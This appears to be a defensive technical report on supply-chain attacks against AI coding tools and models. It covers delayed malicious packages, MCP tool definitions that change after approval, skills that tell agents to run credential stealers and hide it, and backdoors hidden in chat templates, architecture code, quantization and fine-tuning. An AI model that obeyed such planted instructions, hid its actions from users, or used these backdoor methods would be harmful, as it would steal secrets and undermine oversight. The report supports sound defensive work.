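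These collections probably understate how common time bombs are, because they contain only packages that someone has caught. A bomb set for 2028 produces no network traffic or complaints until then, unlike malware that steals passwords on the first day. Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 reports that attacks on npm now often use dormant packages that activate only under particular conditions, to get past automated scanners. Xygeni's *PhantomSync* describes eight working npm packages for cryptocurrency developers that waited only about 37 seconds after import before acting, which could still outlast a quick automated test.

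Scanners on model hubs have also missed malicious code in model files. In early 2025, Hugging Face removed two models after outside researchers found malicious code in them. Its scanner had not flagged the code because it could not properly process the files' unusual structure. The scanner's developers fixed that weakness, but a scanner that searches for known signs of malicious code can still miss it in a file its developers did not anticipate. A list of permitted functions, like the one Trail of Bits uses, avoids part of this problem.

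### How long malicious code stays unnoticed

Measured detection times differ greatly between malware that acts at once and code that has no visible effect. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. For comparison, *Original Sin of npm* (2026) covers accidental security flaws, which also sit in the code without drawing attention.

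| What was in the package | Time until someone reported or removed it |
|---|---|
| 41 malicious releases of hijacked packages, 2018–2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | Median 3.1 hours |
| 174 malicious packages, 2015–2019 (*Backstabber's Knife Collection*) | Median 67 days, average 209 |
| The nine NuGet packages (Pandya) | Ten months to almost three years |
| Accidental flaws in npm packages (*Original Sin of npm*) | Median about 71 months |

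The figures are not strictly comparable. The hijacked packages already had many users who might notice a problem. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that popular malicious packages tended to disappear sooner, while 20% of all the malicious packages it studied had lasted more than 400 days. Registries have also added scanning since then. But the NuGet bombs' lifespan was closer to that of an accidental flaw than to that of password-stealing code, as one would expect of code that does nothing until 2027.

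The difference matters for a popular defence called a cooldown, which means refusing to install any version until it has been public for a set time. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. William Woodruff reports a similar result in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), where eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the problem before it ends. The NuGet packages would have outlasted a cooldown of nine months. Vishal Agarwal, quoted by ReversingLabs, expects patient attackers to delay their payloads for this reason.

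Automated review is at least practical to run on every package. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check. Nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed, and the firm would need to know that before relying on such a scanner.

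Package registries could help measure how often reviewers find a delayed payload before it activates. For each malicious package they remove, they could publish when it appeared, when its payload would first have acted, when someone found it, and whether that person was reading the code, running it or investigating a crash. These records would omit the time bombs that nobody has found, so a median time to discovery based on them would be too optimistic.

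Two independent scanners could give a rough estimate of what is missing. If one finds $a$ malicious packages, the other finds $b$, and $m$ packages are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$
N \approx \frac{ab}{m}
$$

If one scanner finds 100 malicious packages, another finds 80, and 40 are found by both, the estimated total is 200. Together the scanners would have found 140 and missed about 60. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a package missed by one scanner is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both scanners ignore date checks, they would tend to miss the same time bombs, and the estimate would be too low.

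A test with planted packages would not need the assumption. A registry could add 50 harmless packages containing date checks to its scanning and review queue, without offering them for download. Some dates would be written as plain numbers and others disguised. The registry would then count how many of the packages its reviewers had reported after a day, a month and a year.

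## Whether an approved plugin stays what was approved

The firm has less control over its plugins and hosted tool servers than over a package on its own disk. In most of the public cases from 2025 and 2026, someone approved a name, a link or a version number, and the content behind it later changed. About half of these cases were demonstrations by security researchers. The rest were real attacks, and for most of them the number of victims is unknown.

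### How a tool definition instructs a model

A program called the client connects the coding assistant's model to the bug-report server. According to Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, the client requests the server's tool definitions and adds them to the text the model reads. The model uses these definitions to decide when to call a tool and what to send it.

An instruction hidden in a tool's definition can therefore work like an instruction from the user. Trail of Bits tested this with a tool that supposedly looked up details of the user's computer. Its description also contained an instruction to add a prefix to every command the model ran, and the prefix gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home folder. Claude Desktop and the other clients in the test followed the instruction while using other tools. The model never had to call the malicious tool, so asking the user to approve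 each call to it would not have helped.

Write the model's input as $(d, u)$, where $d$ is the set of tool definitions and $u$ is everything else. An auditor who approves the definitions $d_0$ has tested

$$
p_\theta(y \mid d_0, u)
$$

If the server later sends $d_1$, the firm is running $p_\theta(y \mid d_1, u)$. The weights are the same, but the earlier tests give no information about how the model responds to an instruction it had not yet received.

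MCP lets a server notify the client that its tools have changed, so that the client fetches the list again. Honest servers need this to add a tool or correct a description, but a dishonest server can use it to deliver $d_1$.

### Approvals that outlived the content

Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025, with no victims, using a tool server that at first offered a harmless tool. According to *Deadbugz*, a Pillar Security report (Fogel, 2026), the server later changed the tool's description, which made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate WhatsApp server that the user trusted. Anyone who inspected either server on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

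A few months later, Check Point Research found that the code editor Cursor could run a changed command without asking for approval again. A software project can include a configuration file that lists tool servers and the command that starts each one. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, written by the maker of a tool that checks such servers, explains that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and then recorded only that it had been approved. Someone with access to the shared project could change the command afterwards, and Cursor would run the new one whenever a colleague opened the project.

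Check Point reported this flaw, CVE-2025-54136, on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it 13 days later. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Herkos mentions no attack that used the flaw. It says its scanner would have missed the swap, because the scanner compares tool descriptions and the change was in the command.

Fogel writes that the counterfeit package postmark-mcp gained real users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing email. A careful review of the earlier version would have found a working email tool. Harm is likely, but its extent is unclear because Fogel gives no figure for the stolen messages. The security company Koi later documented another MCP package that began as a working tool and gained backdoors through an update.

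### Skills that changed after listing

A skill can become harmful without any edit to its own files. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that directed agents to a web address for further instructions. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). AIR then replaced the content at that address.

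Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's traces on the code-hosting site GitHub, including the review in which a project accepted it. He argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack, because review and use happen at different times. AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents, but Hoppe cautions that this is AIR's own figure and that AIR sells security products. AIR has also reported that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, and says this affected 134,000 agents.

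A real attacker used a similar delay the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 5 July the attacker published unaltered copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a name that resembled the real maker's. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program. The program searched the machine for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets and sent them to the attacker.

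The main file of each skill still described legitimate work. Makers of skills often split the instructions into several files so that the agent opens each one only when it needs it. The attacker took advantage of this by putting the malicious instructions in a guide that an agent would open only to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills also sent the agent to another skill that referred to the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file would have seen no harmful command.

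Zenity found the skills late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in isolation before a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Users had been exposed for about 22 days. The same attacker had also published two malicious Python packages in July, and other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the second within an hour. The packages contained the code that carried out the theft, and many companies scan code on PyPI, whereas the visible part of the skills was an ordinary-looking installation guide.

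A one-week cooldown would not have protected users of these skills. A firm that waited seven days after the first listing would have installed them on 12 July, one day after they became malicious. Waiting seven days after each change would have delayed the malicious version only until 18 July, two weeks before Zenity found it.

By August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills. That figure is the sum of the counts for each skill, so a person who installed six could be counted six times. It also includes installations made before 11 July. In its own tests, Zenity captured the program collecting credentials, but it does not know how many people were affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty names. Removing the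 skills from the registry did not delete the copies on users' machines, so users have to do that themselves.

Surveys of skills give only a rough idea of how common such attacks are. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. He also cites a study by the security company Snyk that found a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but Snyk's category includes passwords left in files by mistake. A survey also records only what each skill contains on the day, so one carried out on 10 July would have counted the copied Paperclip skills as harmless.

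### A server that waited for three calls

The harmful instructions in Deadbugz were already in the server when it was first offered, but the server withheld them. Pillar Security published its findings on Deadbugz on 12 August 2026. The server offered two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, sent different tool definitions. These contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the record of past commands, and to hide this from the user.

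Someone using the GitHub account zellkernel tried to get the server into other people's projects. In 74 minutes on 10 August, the account submitted 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject. Seventeen added the hosted server's address to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's own machine, and two were requests to list the server in a directory.

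When Pillar reviewed the requests, maintainers had closed 19 and four were still open. GitHub showed none as merged, although a maintainer could have copied a change in by hand. Pillar confirmed that the server sent the malicious definitions but reported no stolen credentials. Its findings therefore show that attackers use this sort of trigger, but not that this attack succeeded.

The server's source code was public and contained the counter, so an auditor could have found the trigger by reading the code. A tester would have needed to make three calls and then request the definitions again. A tester who saved the definitions at the start and never requested them again would have missed the change, even after a hundred calls.

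### Why a longer test is not enough

Suppose an auditor always makes $n$ calls to a server, checking the definitions after each one. Compare an honest server with one that changes its definitions after $k$ calls, where $k > n$. Both give the same replies throughout the test, so the auditor can't tell them apart and must either reject the honest server or accept the malicious one. Increasing $n$ catches more servers, but an attacker who knows or guesses the new limit can choose a larger $k$.

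The auditor could keep the length of the test secret and vary it at random. Let $N$ be the number of calls in the test and $c$ its average. Then, by Markov's inequality,

$$
\Pr[N \ge k] \le \frac{c}{k}
$$

If the tests average 20 calls, at least 99% of them will end before a trigger set at 2,000 calls activates, however the auditor varies their length.

A high threshold also has disadvantages for the attacker. People who try the server a few times and stop never reach it. An assistant that makes 100 calls a day would take 20 days to reach 2,000, which leaves time for someone to read the code or report the server. Deadbugz needed only three calls to activate, so it would have affected almost every regular user, but a fairly short test could have caught it.

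Comparing definitions avoids having to guess $k$. If the client compares every new set of definitions with the approved set before passing it to the model, it will detect a change whether it comes after three calls or three thousand. This works only if the payload appears in the definitions. It would miss a server that leaves them unchanged but, after 2,000 calls, begins to misuse the data it receives.

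### Why users cannot hash a hosted server

The user of a hosted server never receives its code, so they have no file to hash. The operator could publish a hash of the code, but the user couldn't confirm that the server was running that code. Pillar could match the behaviour of the Deadbugz server to its public source because the attacker had published the real program. A more careful attacker could have published a clean version and run a different one.

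The firm can fingerprint the tool definitions but not the replies to tool calls. A search for bug reports should return different text from week to week, so there is no approved reply to compare it with. Yet instructions hidden in a reply could have much the same effect as instructions in a definition.

Even for Deadbugz, a fingerprint of the tool definitions alone would have missed part of the change. The server also supplied prompts (ready-made instructions that a client can request), and these changed after the third call too. The fingerprint should therefore cover all the text that the server presents as fixed.

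### Plugin4Shell: a pin without a check

Pinning should work for a plugin that the firm installs on its own machines, but only if the agent that installs it enforces the pin. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to do so.

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, as Constantin notes in *Plugin4Shell* (2026). An attacker who had it could make the agent install other code and still report a correct installation. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on a machine without the user doing anything. The review had been accurate, and the marketplace still listed the reviewed commit.

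AIR found the flaw by building its own exploits, and Trent reports no attack that used the flaw. AIR has a commercial interest, since it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem because the agent interprets the pin. A marketplace could block one version of the attack by accepting only repositories on certain hosts, but this would not protect users of Gemini CLI.

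### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. They were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Anthropic had not made the copies, and its official channels still offered the genuine extension.

Cursor explained the cause two weeks later. The attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside AI company, and that Fireworks had exposed. The attacker then went through several of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential, which gave access to the marketplace's cache, where the copies that users download are stored. The malicious files were never on Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor gets its extensions, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent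 security incident*. A reviewer who inspected the extension at Open VSX would have approved a different file from the one Cursor's users received.

The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. It sent details of the machine to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access. Cursor says the remote access failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The code still left behind the attacker's login key and its own background scripts, so removing the extension might not be enough.

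Cursor says that at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious copy, but has not said how many ran it. Some users probably installed it without choosing to, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, according to a security company's chief technology officer cited in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The officer initially said that the copy came from Anthropic's official marketplace account. Cursor later said that the attacker had put the files directly into the cache, where they appeared under Anthropic's name.

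### Which control would have caught which case

The table applies four controls to these cases. A version pin keeps the firm on one version number or commit. A file hash checks the files that arrive, and a fingerprint of the tool definition checks the text a server sends. With renewed approval, a client that detects a change in a component stops using it until someone approves it again. The answers assume that the firm approved the component while it was harmless and that the control worked.

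| Case | Version pin | File hash | Fingerprint of tool definition | Renewed approval on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' demonstration | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136 | No | Yes, if it covers the configuration file | No | Yes; this was the fix |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | Yes | Only if the definition changed too | Yes, if it covers updates |
| AIR's skill with a link | No | No | Does not apply | No |
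| Copied Paperclip skills | Yes | Yes, if it covers every file | Does not apply | Yes, if it covers every file |
| Deadbugz | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plugin4Shell | No | Yes, of the installed files | No | No; the agent saw no change |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | Only to an earlier version | Yes, with a hash from a clean source | Does not apply | Doubtful |

File hashes would have caught five of the eight cases, and fingerprints of tool definitions would have caught two of the remaining three. AIR's skill would have passed both checks because its own text never changed. To catch it, the firm would have had to save a copy of the linked page and compare later versions against it, or refuse any skill that fetches instructions from elsewhere.

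In the Cursor case, a firm that computed its first hash from a file in the tampered cache would have recorded the malware as the approved version. Comparing that hash with one from Open VSX or Anthropic would have revealed the difference. Cursor's marketplace could in principle run the same comparison on every cached file before serving it.

Renewed approval also depends on the person who answers the prompt. A programmer asked about the tampered extension would have seen what looked like a routine update from Anthropic and would probably have accepted it. Deadbugz would have been easier to catch, because a text formatter has no reason to mention cloud credentials. Users are much more likely to notice a suspicious change if the client shows the old and new definitions side by side than if it only reports that something has changed.

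None of the four controls helps a firm that first installs a component after it has turned malicious. A firm that found the copied Paperclip skills on 12 July would have approved the malicious version, which would have had a valid hash. The firm would have needed an audit that caught the setup guide, and the registry's scans are not a dependable substitute. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn describes a separate campaign in which one fake skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

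### What the makers have changed

The makers of coding agents have mostly fixed specific flaws. In 2025, Cursor tied each approval to the content of a configuration entry. Trent reports that Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for the Copilot client when AIR published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing it and directed users to another product, Antigravity.

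After the October attack, Cursor checked the other extensions in its marketplace, rebuilt the marketplace and replaced its credentials. It also added scans for exposed passwords and restricted where its credentials could be used. These measures make another break-in less likely, but they don't protect users from a tampered cache once an attacker gets in, whereas a hash check on the user's machine would.

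Progress on tool definitions has been less even. OpenAI continuously reviews the servers in its own directory, but not servers that users connect directly. Trail of Bits recommends warning users whenever a description changes, and Herkos says that Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector blocks a changed server configuration before it runs. In August 2026, Fogel was still urging the makers of MCP clients to record a fingerprint at approval and ask again when it changes, so users cannot assume that their client does this.

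### What freezing can still achieve

These cases support freezing files that the firm stores and checks itself. A firm that had audited postmark-mcp before the update, or the Paperclip skills before 11 July, and then kept those exact files would have avoided the malicious versions. Plugin4Shell is evidence against trusting an agent's report that it has kept to the pinned version, but it gives no reason to doubt a hash that the firm computes from the installed files, because a changed file would produce a different hash.

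The firm could extend this protection by running tool servers on its own machines from source code it has read. A reader of the Deadbugz code could have found the counter before approving the server. But many services exist only in hosted form, and a local server can still fetch instructions or data from elsewhere. In these cases, the firm can freeze the definitions but has to rely on Fogel's other recommendation to enforce limits on sensitive actions, whatever the definitions contain.

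Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. A firm that had pinned Claude Code itself to a version before 2.1.179 would have kept the flaw that made its plugin pins unreliable. To get the fix, it would have had to accept and audit new code from Anthropic.

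## Hidden behaviour in the files around a model, or switched on by later changes

The firm can pin its model as it pins a plugin, but it first has to decide what counts as the model. A download usually contains weights, a chat template and settings, and sometimes the code that defines the network. The firm may then alter the weights to suit its hardware or its task. In demonstrations, researchers have planted backdoors in the template and in the code without changing the learned weights, and have built models that pass tests as released but misbehave after an ordinary alteration.

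### Chat templates

The chat template is a small program that runs on every request and arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. Many people download models as GGUF files, which combine the weights, template and settings. Developers of open models typically release only full-precision weights, so other people make most of the GGUF files, and any of them could change the template before uploading the file.

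Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what such a change could do. They left the model's weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to the template. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template gave the model a hidden instruction. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original, so no test without the phrase could have distinguished the two templates.

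They tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. With the original template, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template, accuracy was about the same when the trigger was absent but fell to 15% when it was present. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One question asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. The correct answer is the priesthood, but with the trigger present, a model answered that he was to be a doctor. The trigger was a polite request to answer precisely, which an ordinary user might well type.

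In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a link of the attacker's choice. When the link was visible, they included it in about 90% of triggered answers, and never without the trigger. Results on three of the models differed by less than five percentage points on average across four inference engines, the programs that run models. Switching engines would not have protected users, because each engine executes the template before the model runs.

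The most concerning result for the firm is from a test on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When a developer asked the agent to make a web application ready for production, it did so but also inserted a script from the attacker's server, which it left out of its summary of the changes. In five trials without that request, the generated files were clean. The attack was less reliable on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, where it succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models but only 19% with a third. The third model often addressed only the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

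Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. A screenshot of one shows a completed security scan with no warning. The template contained no malware or unsafe code for Hugging Face's scanners to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, attacked nine models through their templates and also found that the platform's checks missed the change. They asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it caught only a small fraction.

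The firm has a simpler check, because a template is readable text. It can extract the template from its download and compare it line by line with the developer's original, as Fogel and colleagues recommend. Comparing the weights would reveal nothing. A hub could not reject every template that differs from the original, since many organisations customise theirs for good reasons, but the firm would have only one set of differences to read.

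A hub might also be able to read every template. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could read each of these once, then hold back any new template until someone had read it. The team would still have to recognise malicious templates when reading them.

### Architecture code

In Gu and colleagues' attack, the user chose the network's structure, so the attacker had to hide the trigger in the weights. A supplier who also provides the architecture code, which determines how the weights turn an input into an output, can put a trigger detector in that code instead. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the architecture code of models that handle both images and text.

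Two such models refused to answer harmless questions about pictures in 98.7% to 100% of cases when the question contained the trigger. In another test, both models labelled every harmful image as harmless. Their accuracy without the trigger did not change. The backdoor was an explicit condition in the code, so someone reading the code could in principle find it.

Briglia and colleagues tested whether people would notice a backdoor in a model's code. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. Without mentioning backdoors, they gave the practitioners 15 minutes to say which version they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored version for one model, and ten did for the other. None raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found one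 of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

Eleven of the 14 participants were students, and they had only 20 minutes to review four files of unfamiliar code, so a professional auditor would probably do better. But the task was also easier than a real audit. Participants received only the relevant files, each with a clean version for comparison, though they weren't told which version was clean. Some said they based their choice on features that seemed extra. An auditor who knows which version is the developer's original has a large advantage, because the added code made up only 1–1.5% of the file.

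Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that learns how a model's internal state normally changes from layer to layer and flags requests that depart from that pattern. On one model, it caught all 500 triggered requests and falsely flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On the other, it caught 92.4% and falsely flagged 9.93%. At the 2.6% rate, a firm with 10,000 clean requests a day would get about 260 false alarms daily. The detector can react only after the trigger arrives, and Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

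### A backdoor that counts its triggers

A model's weights don't record past use, so a backdoor that waits for its five-hundredth trigger needs something else to count the triggers. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort short texts into categories, and added a small module to it. The module counted triggers and suppressed the backdoor until the count reached 500, then pushed the model's answer to the attacker's chosen category.

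Once active, the backdoor succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered texts across four datasets. Ding and colleagues summarise the accuracy on clean texts as over 94%, but their detailed results range from 84.6% to 95.5%. The clean model's accuracy varied about as much, and the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The backdoor activated before the five-hundredth trigger only a few times, always after the four-hundredth, so a tester who had guessed the trigger and tried it 300 times would have seen nothing wrong.

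Four existing defences reduced the attack's success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points on the one dataset where Ding and colleagues tested them. These defences examined inputs, training samples and the model's responses, but none involved reading the added module. The researchers concede that a person inspecting the model by hand might find the module. They also argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday words as triggers, but they have not shown this because their experiments used rare strings of letters.

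The counter makes the attack easier to detect for an auditor who reads the whole package. A text classifier has no obvious need to remember how many requests it has handled, so any code that stores this number deserves an explanation. If the firm takes only the weights and runs them with architecture code from a source it trusts, it doesn't run the counter. Some formats make this harder. An ONNX file, for example, contains the network's calculations as well as its weights, so the auditor has to inspect those calculations too.

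### Quantization as the trigger

According to Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, researchers first showed in the early 2020s that quantization could activate hidden behaviour in image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues extended this to language models in 2024. The attack is possible because quantization rounds the weights, and many different weights round to the same value. In the simplest scheme, a weight $w$ becomes

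$$
\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)
$$

where $s$ is the step between the values that the smaller format can store. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Over billions of weights, such differences can separate a model that behaves well from one that does not, and yet both can round to the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models with the same quantized form need not behave alike at full precision. Good test results for the original therefore do not guarantee good behaviour after rounding.

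Dardini and colleagues tested this with two models that translate English military messages into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model confused friend and enemy in any of the test messages. After quantization, one model reversed them in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the planted error easier to learn, so the figure is weak evidence about real radio traffic. How much of the behaviour survived depended on the quantization method and the type of model, as well as the number of bits kept per weight.

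Zhan and colleagues' attack also works through pruning and merging, and it was similarly sensitive to the user's settings. The table shows how often one of their models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, put a planted brand name in its answers. Before any change, it did so about 1% of the time. GPTQ is a quantization method that uses sample text to decide how to round, and Wanda is a pruning method.

| What the user does | Answers with the brand name |
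|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits, default sample text | 16% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits, three other sample texts | 82–95% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 99% |
| Wanda, removing 10% of the weights | 2% |
| Wanda, removing 20% | 47% |
| Wanda, removing 30% | 98% |

If the firm tested an 8-bit version and later switched to 3 bits to save memory, it would have learned almost nothing from the test about the model it was now running. Even a test of the version in use can miss a planted behaviour that also needs a trigger. In another of Zhan and colleagues' scenarios, after one common form of quantization, the attacked Llama model switched to Chinese on 95% of prompts that contained a three-word phrase and on none that didn't.

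Several defences try to repair the quantized model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes *QVec*, which tries to counteract the change that quantization makes to the weights. It largely restored the security of code from models whose output had been secure as little as 2.7% of the time. Seo and colleagues object that choosing the right settings for QVec requires measuring how well the attack is working, which a firm that doesn't know whether its model is compromised cannot do.

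Seo and colleagues' own method needs no such knowledge. It gives each part of the quantized model and its full-precision counterpart the same harmless inputs, finds the main differences between their outputs, and adds a correction. In three small models, quantization had raised compliance with harmful requests to between 82% and 92%. The full correction brought this below 4% and slightly raised the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well at one strength, but with weaker noise one model still complied with 33% of harmful requests.

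The repair relies on the full-precision model behaving well. If that model has an ordinary backdoor with a trigger phrase, making the quantized version match it more closely will not remove the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning, merging and new hardware

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models whose hidden behaviour appeared after users fine-tuned them on harmless data. The table compares one of these, a version of Llama-3.2-3B, with the ordinary release of the same model.

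| Share of harmful requests the model complied with | Ordinary model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| After fine-tuning on general instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| After fine-tuning on code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| After fine-tuning on medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the attacked model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. Fine-tuning could also make the firm's model less safe without an attacker. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on harmless code made it almost ten times as likely to comply with a harmful request.

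Some of Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that their attack is less robust than they claim. After fine-tuning on medical questions, a smaller model that they had built to insert advertising used the planted phrase in 43.6% of answers. Doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, cut that to 0.6%. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights cut it to 8.8%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the behaviour also tends not to appear when the user's training data teach the opposite. The largest model that Gloaguen and colleagues attacked had about 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on the bigger models that firms often use for coding.

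Their main advice is to test for safety after fine-tuning. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user could find it early in a long run. They also suggest quantizing the model or adding noise to it before fine-tuning, as a way to provoke the behaviour with less compute.

Merging can have a similar effect. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes language models that are safe separately but lose their safety training when a user combines them, so testing each model before merging would miss the attack. Unlike earlier attacks on merged models, this one doesn't need a trigger in the input, which defenders could look for.

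A compiler converts a model into a program suited to particular hardware. This leaves the weights unchanged but affects how the machine does the arithmetic, which can slightly alter the results. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), six models behaved normally before compilation, but afterwards their triggers worked every time. The same study found that such small differences created usable triggers in 31 of 100 real models, without anyone having planted a backdoor.

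Even moving the same file to another graphics card can change a model's output, because different cards may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture received one label on one card and a different label on another. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of cards. It worked for only a handful of chosen pictures per model, so it threatens a coding assistant much less than a planted template does. Still, the results of a test on a developer's workstation may not hold exactly for the production server.

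### Auditing the assembled system

The firm should therefore audit the system it will run, with the final weights, template, architecture code, inference engine and settings, on the hardware it will use. Dardini and colleagues call the difference between the tested model and the running one the "validation–deployment gap", and argue that certification must include the final configuration. The developer's published safety results cannot cover this difference, because the developer does not know what changes each user will make.

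A supporter of freezing could still say that one audit is enough if the firm audits the assembled system and then changes nothing. This is a good answer to behaviour that appears as soon as the firm quantizes or fine-tunes the model, since the audit would come after the change. It also answers the template and architecture attacks if the auditor reads those files and recognises what is wrong.

Even with the files frozen, Ding and colleagues' counter would reach 500, so the auditor must also check whether the system can store anything between requests. Any trigger the audit missed would stay in place for as long as the firm used the frozen system.

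The assembly is also unlikely to stay fixed for long. The firm will want security fixes for its inference engine, and it may replace its graphics cards or fine-tune the model on newer code. After each change, at least part of the audit must be repeated. If only the template has changed, a reviewer can read the new lines and run a short set of tests. Quantizing the model differently or fine-tuning it again produces new weights, so the results of earlier behavioural tests no longer apply.

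## What continuous verification would require and what it would miss

A firm that keeps changing its system has to keep checking it. Full continuous verification would have eight parts, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, the firm needs a record of the approved version of a component to compare the current version with it, and it has to know it has the component to make that record.

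The table shows which source of delay each part deals with: a hidden condition, a change after the audit, or a later step such as quantization.

| Part | What the firm does | Source of delay it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every component, including those that other components bring in | All three, because the other parts depend on it |
| Baseline | Records hashes, tool definitions and test results at approval | Change after the audit; later steps, if the tests cover the assembled system |
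| Check at each load | Compares what is about to run with the baseline | Change after the audit |
| Renewed approval | Holds back a changed component until someone has reviewed the change | Change after the audit; the firm's own later steps |
| Repeated scanning | Scans unchanged components again as scanners improve | Hidden condition |
| Observation in use | Looks for behaviour that departs from the baseline | All three, once the behaviour starts |
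| Logs | Keeps records long enough to trace a late activation | All three, after the harm |
| Withdrawal | Stops a component and all its copies quickly | All three, after detection |

### Recording what the firm approved

The inventory has to include parts that nobody at the firm chose, such as the copy of LiteLLM that an editor plugin installed as a dependency. For the model, it has to list the template, architecture code, inference engine and settings as well as the weights.

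For files, the baseline is a list of hashes. For tool servers, the firm has to save the tool definitions itself, because the official MCP registry does not store them. In August 2026, Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records for the registry's 21,643 servers (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). None contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one.

The firm's agent software may not save the tool definitions either. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, an unsigned and undated post, clients such as Claude Desktop and Cursor hold the definitions in memory and never write them to a log that a security team can read. The post recommends placing a gateway between agents and servers to record every definition. A gateway cannot record definitions from a tool server that runs as a local program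 on a programmer's laptop, because that traffic never crosses the network.

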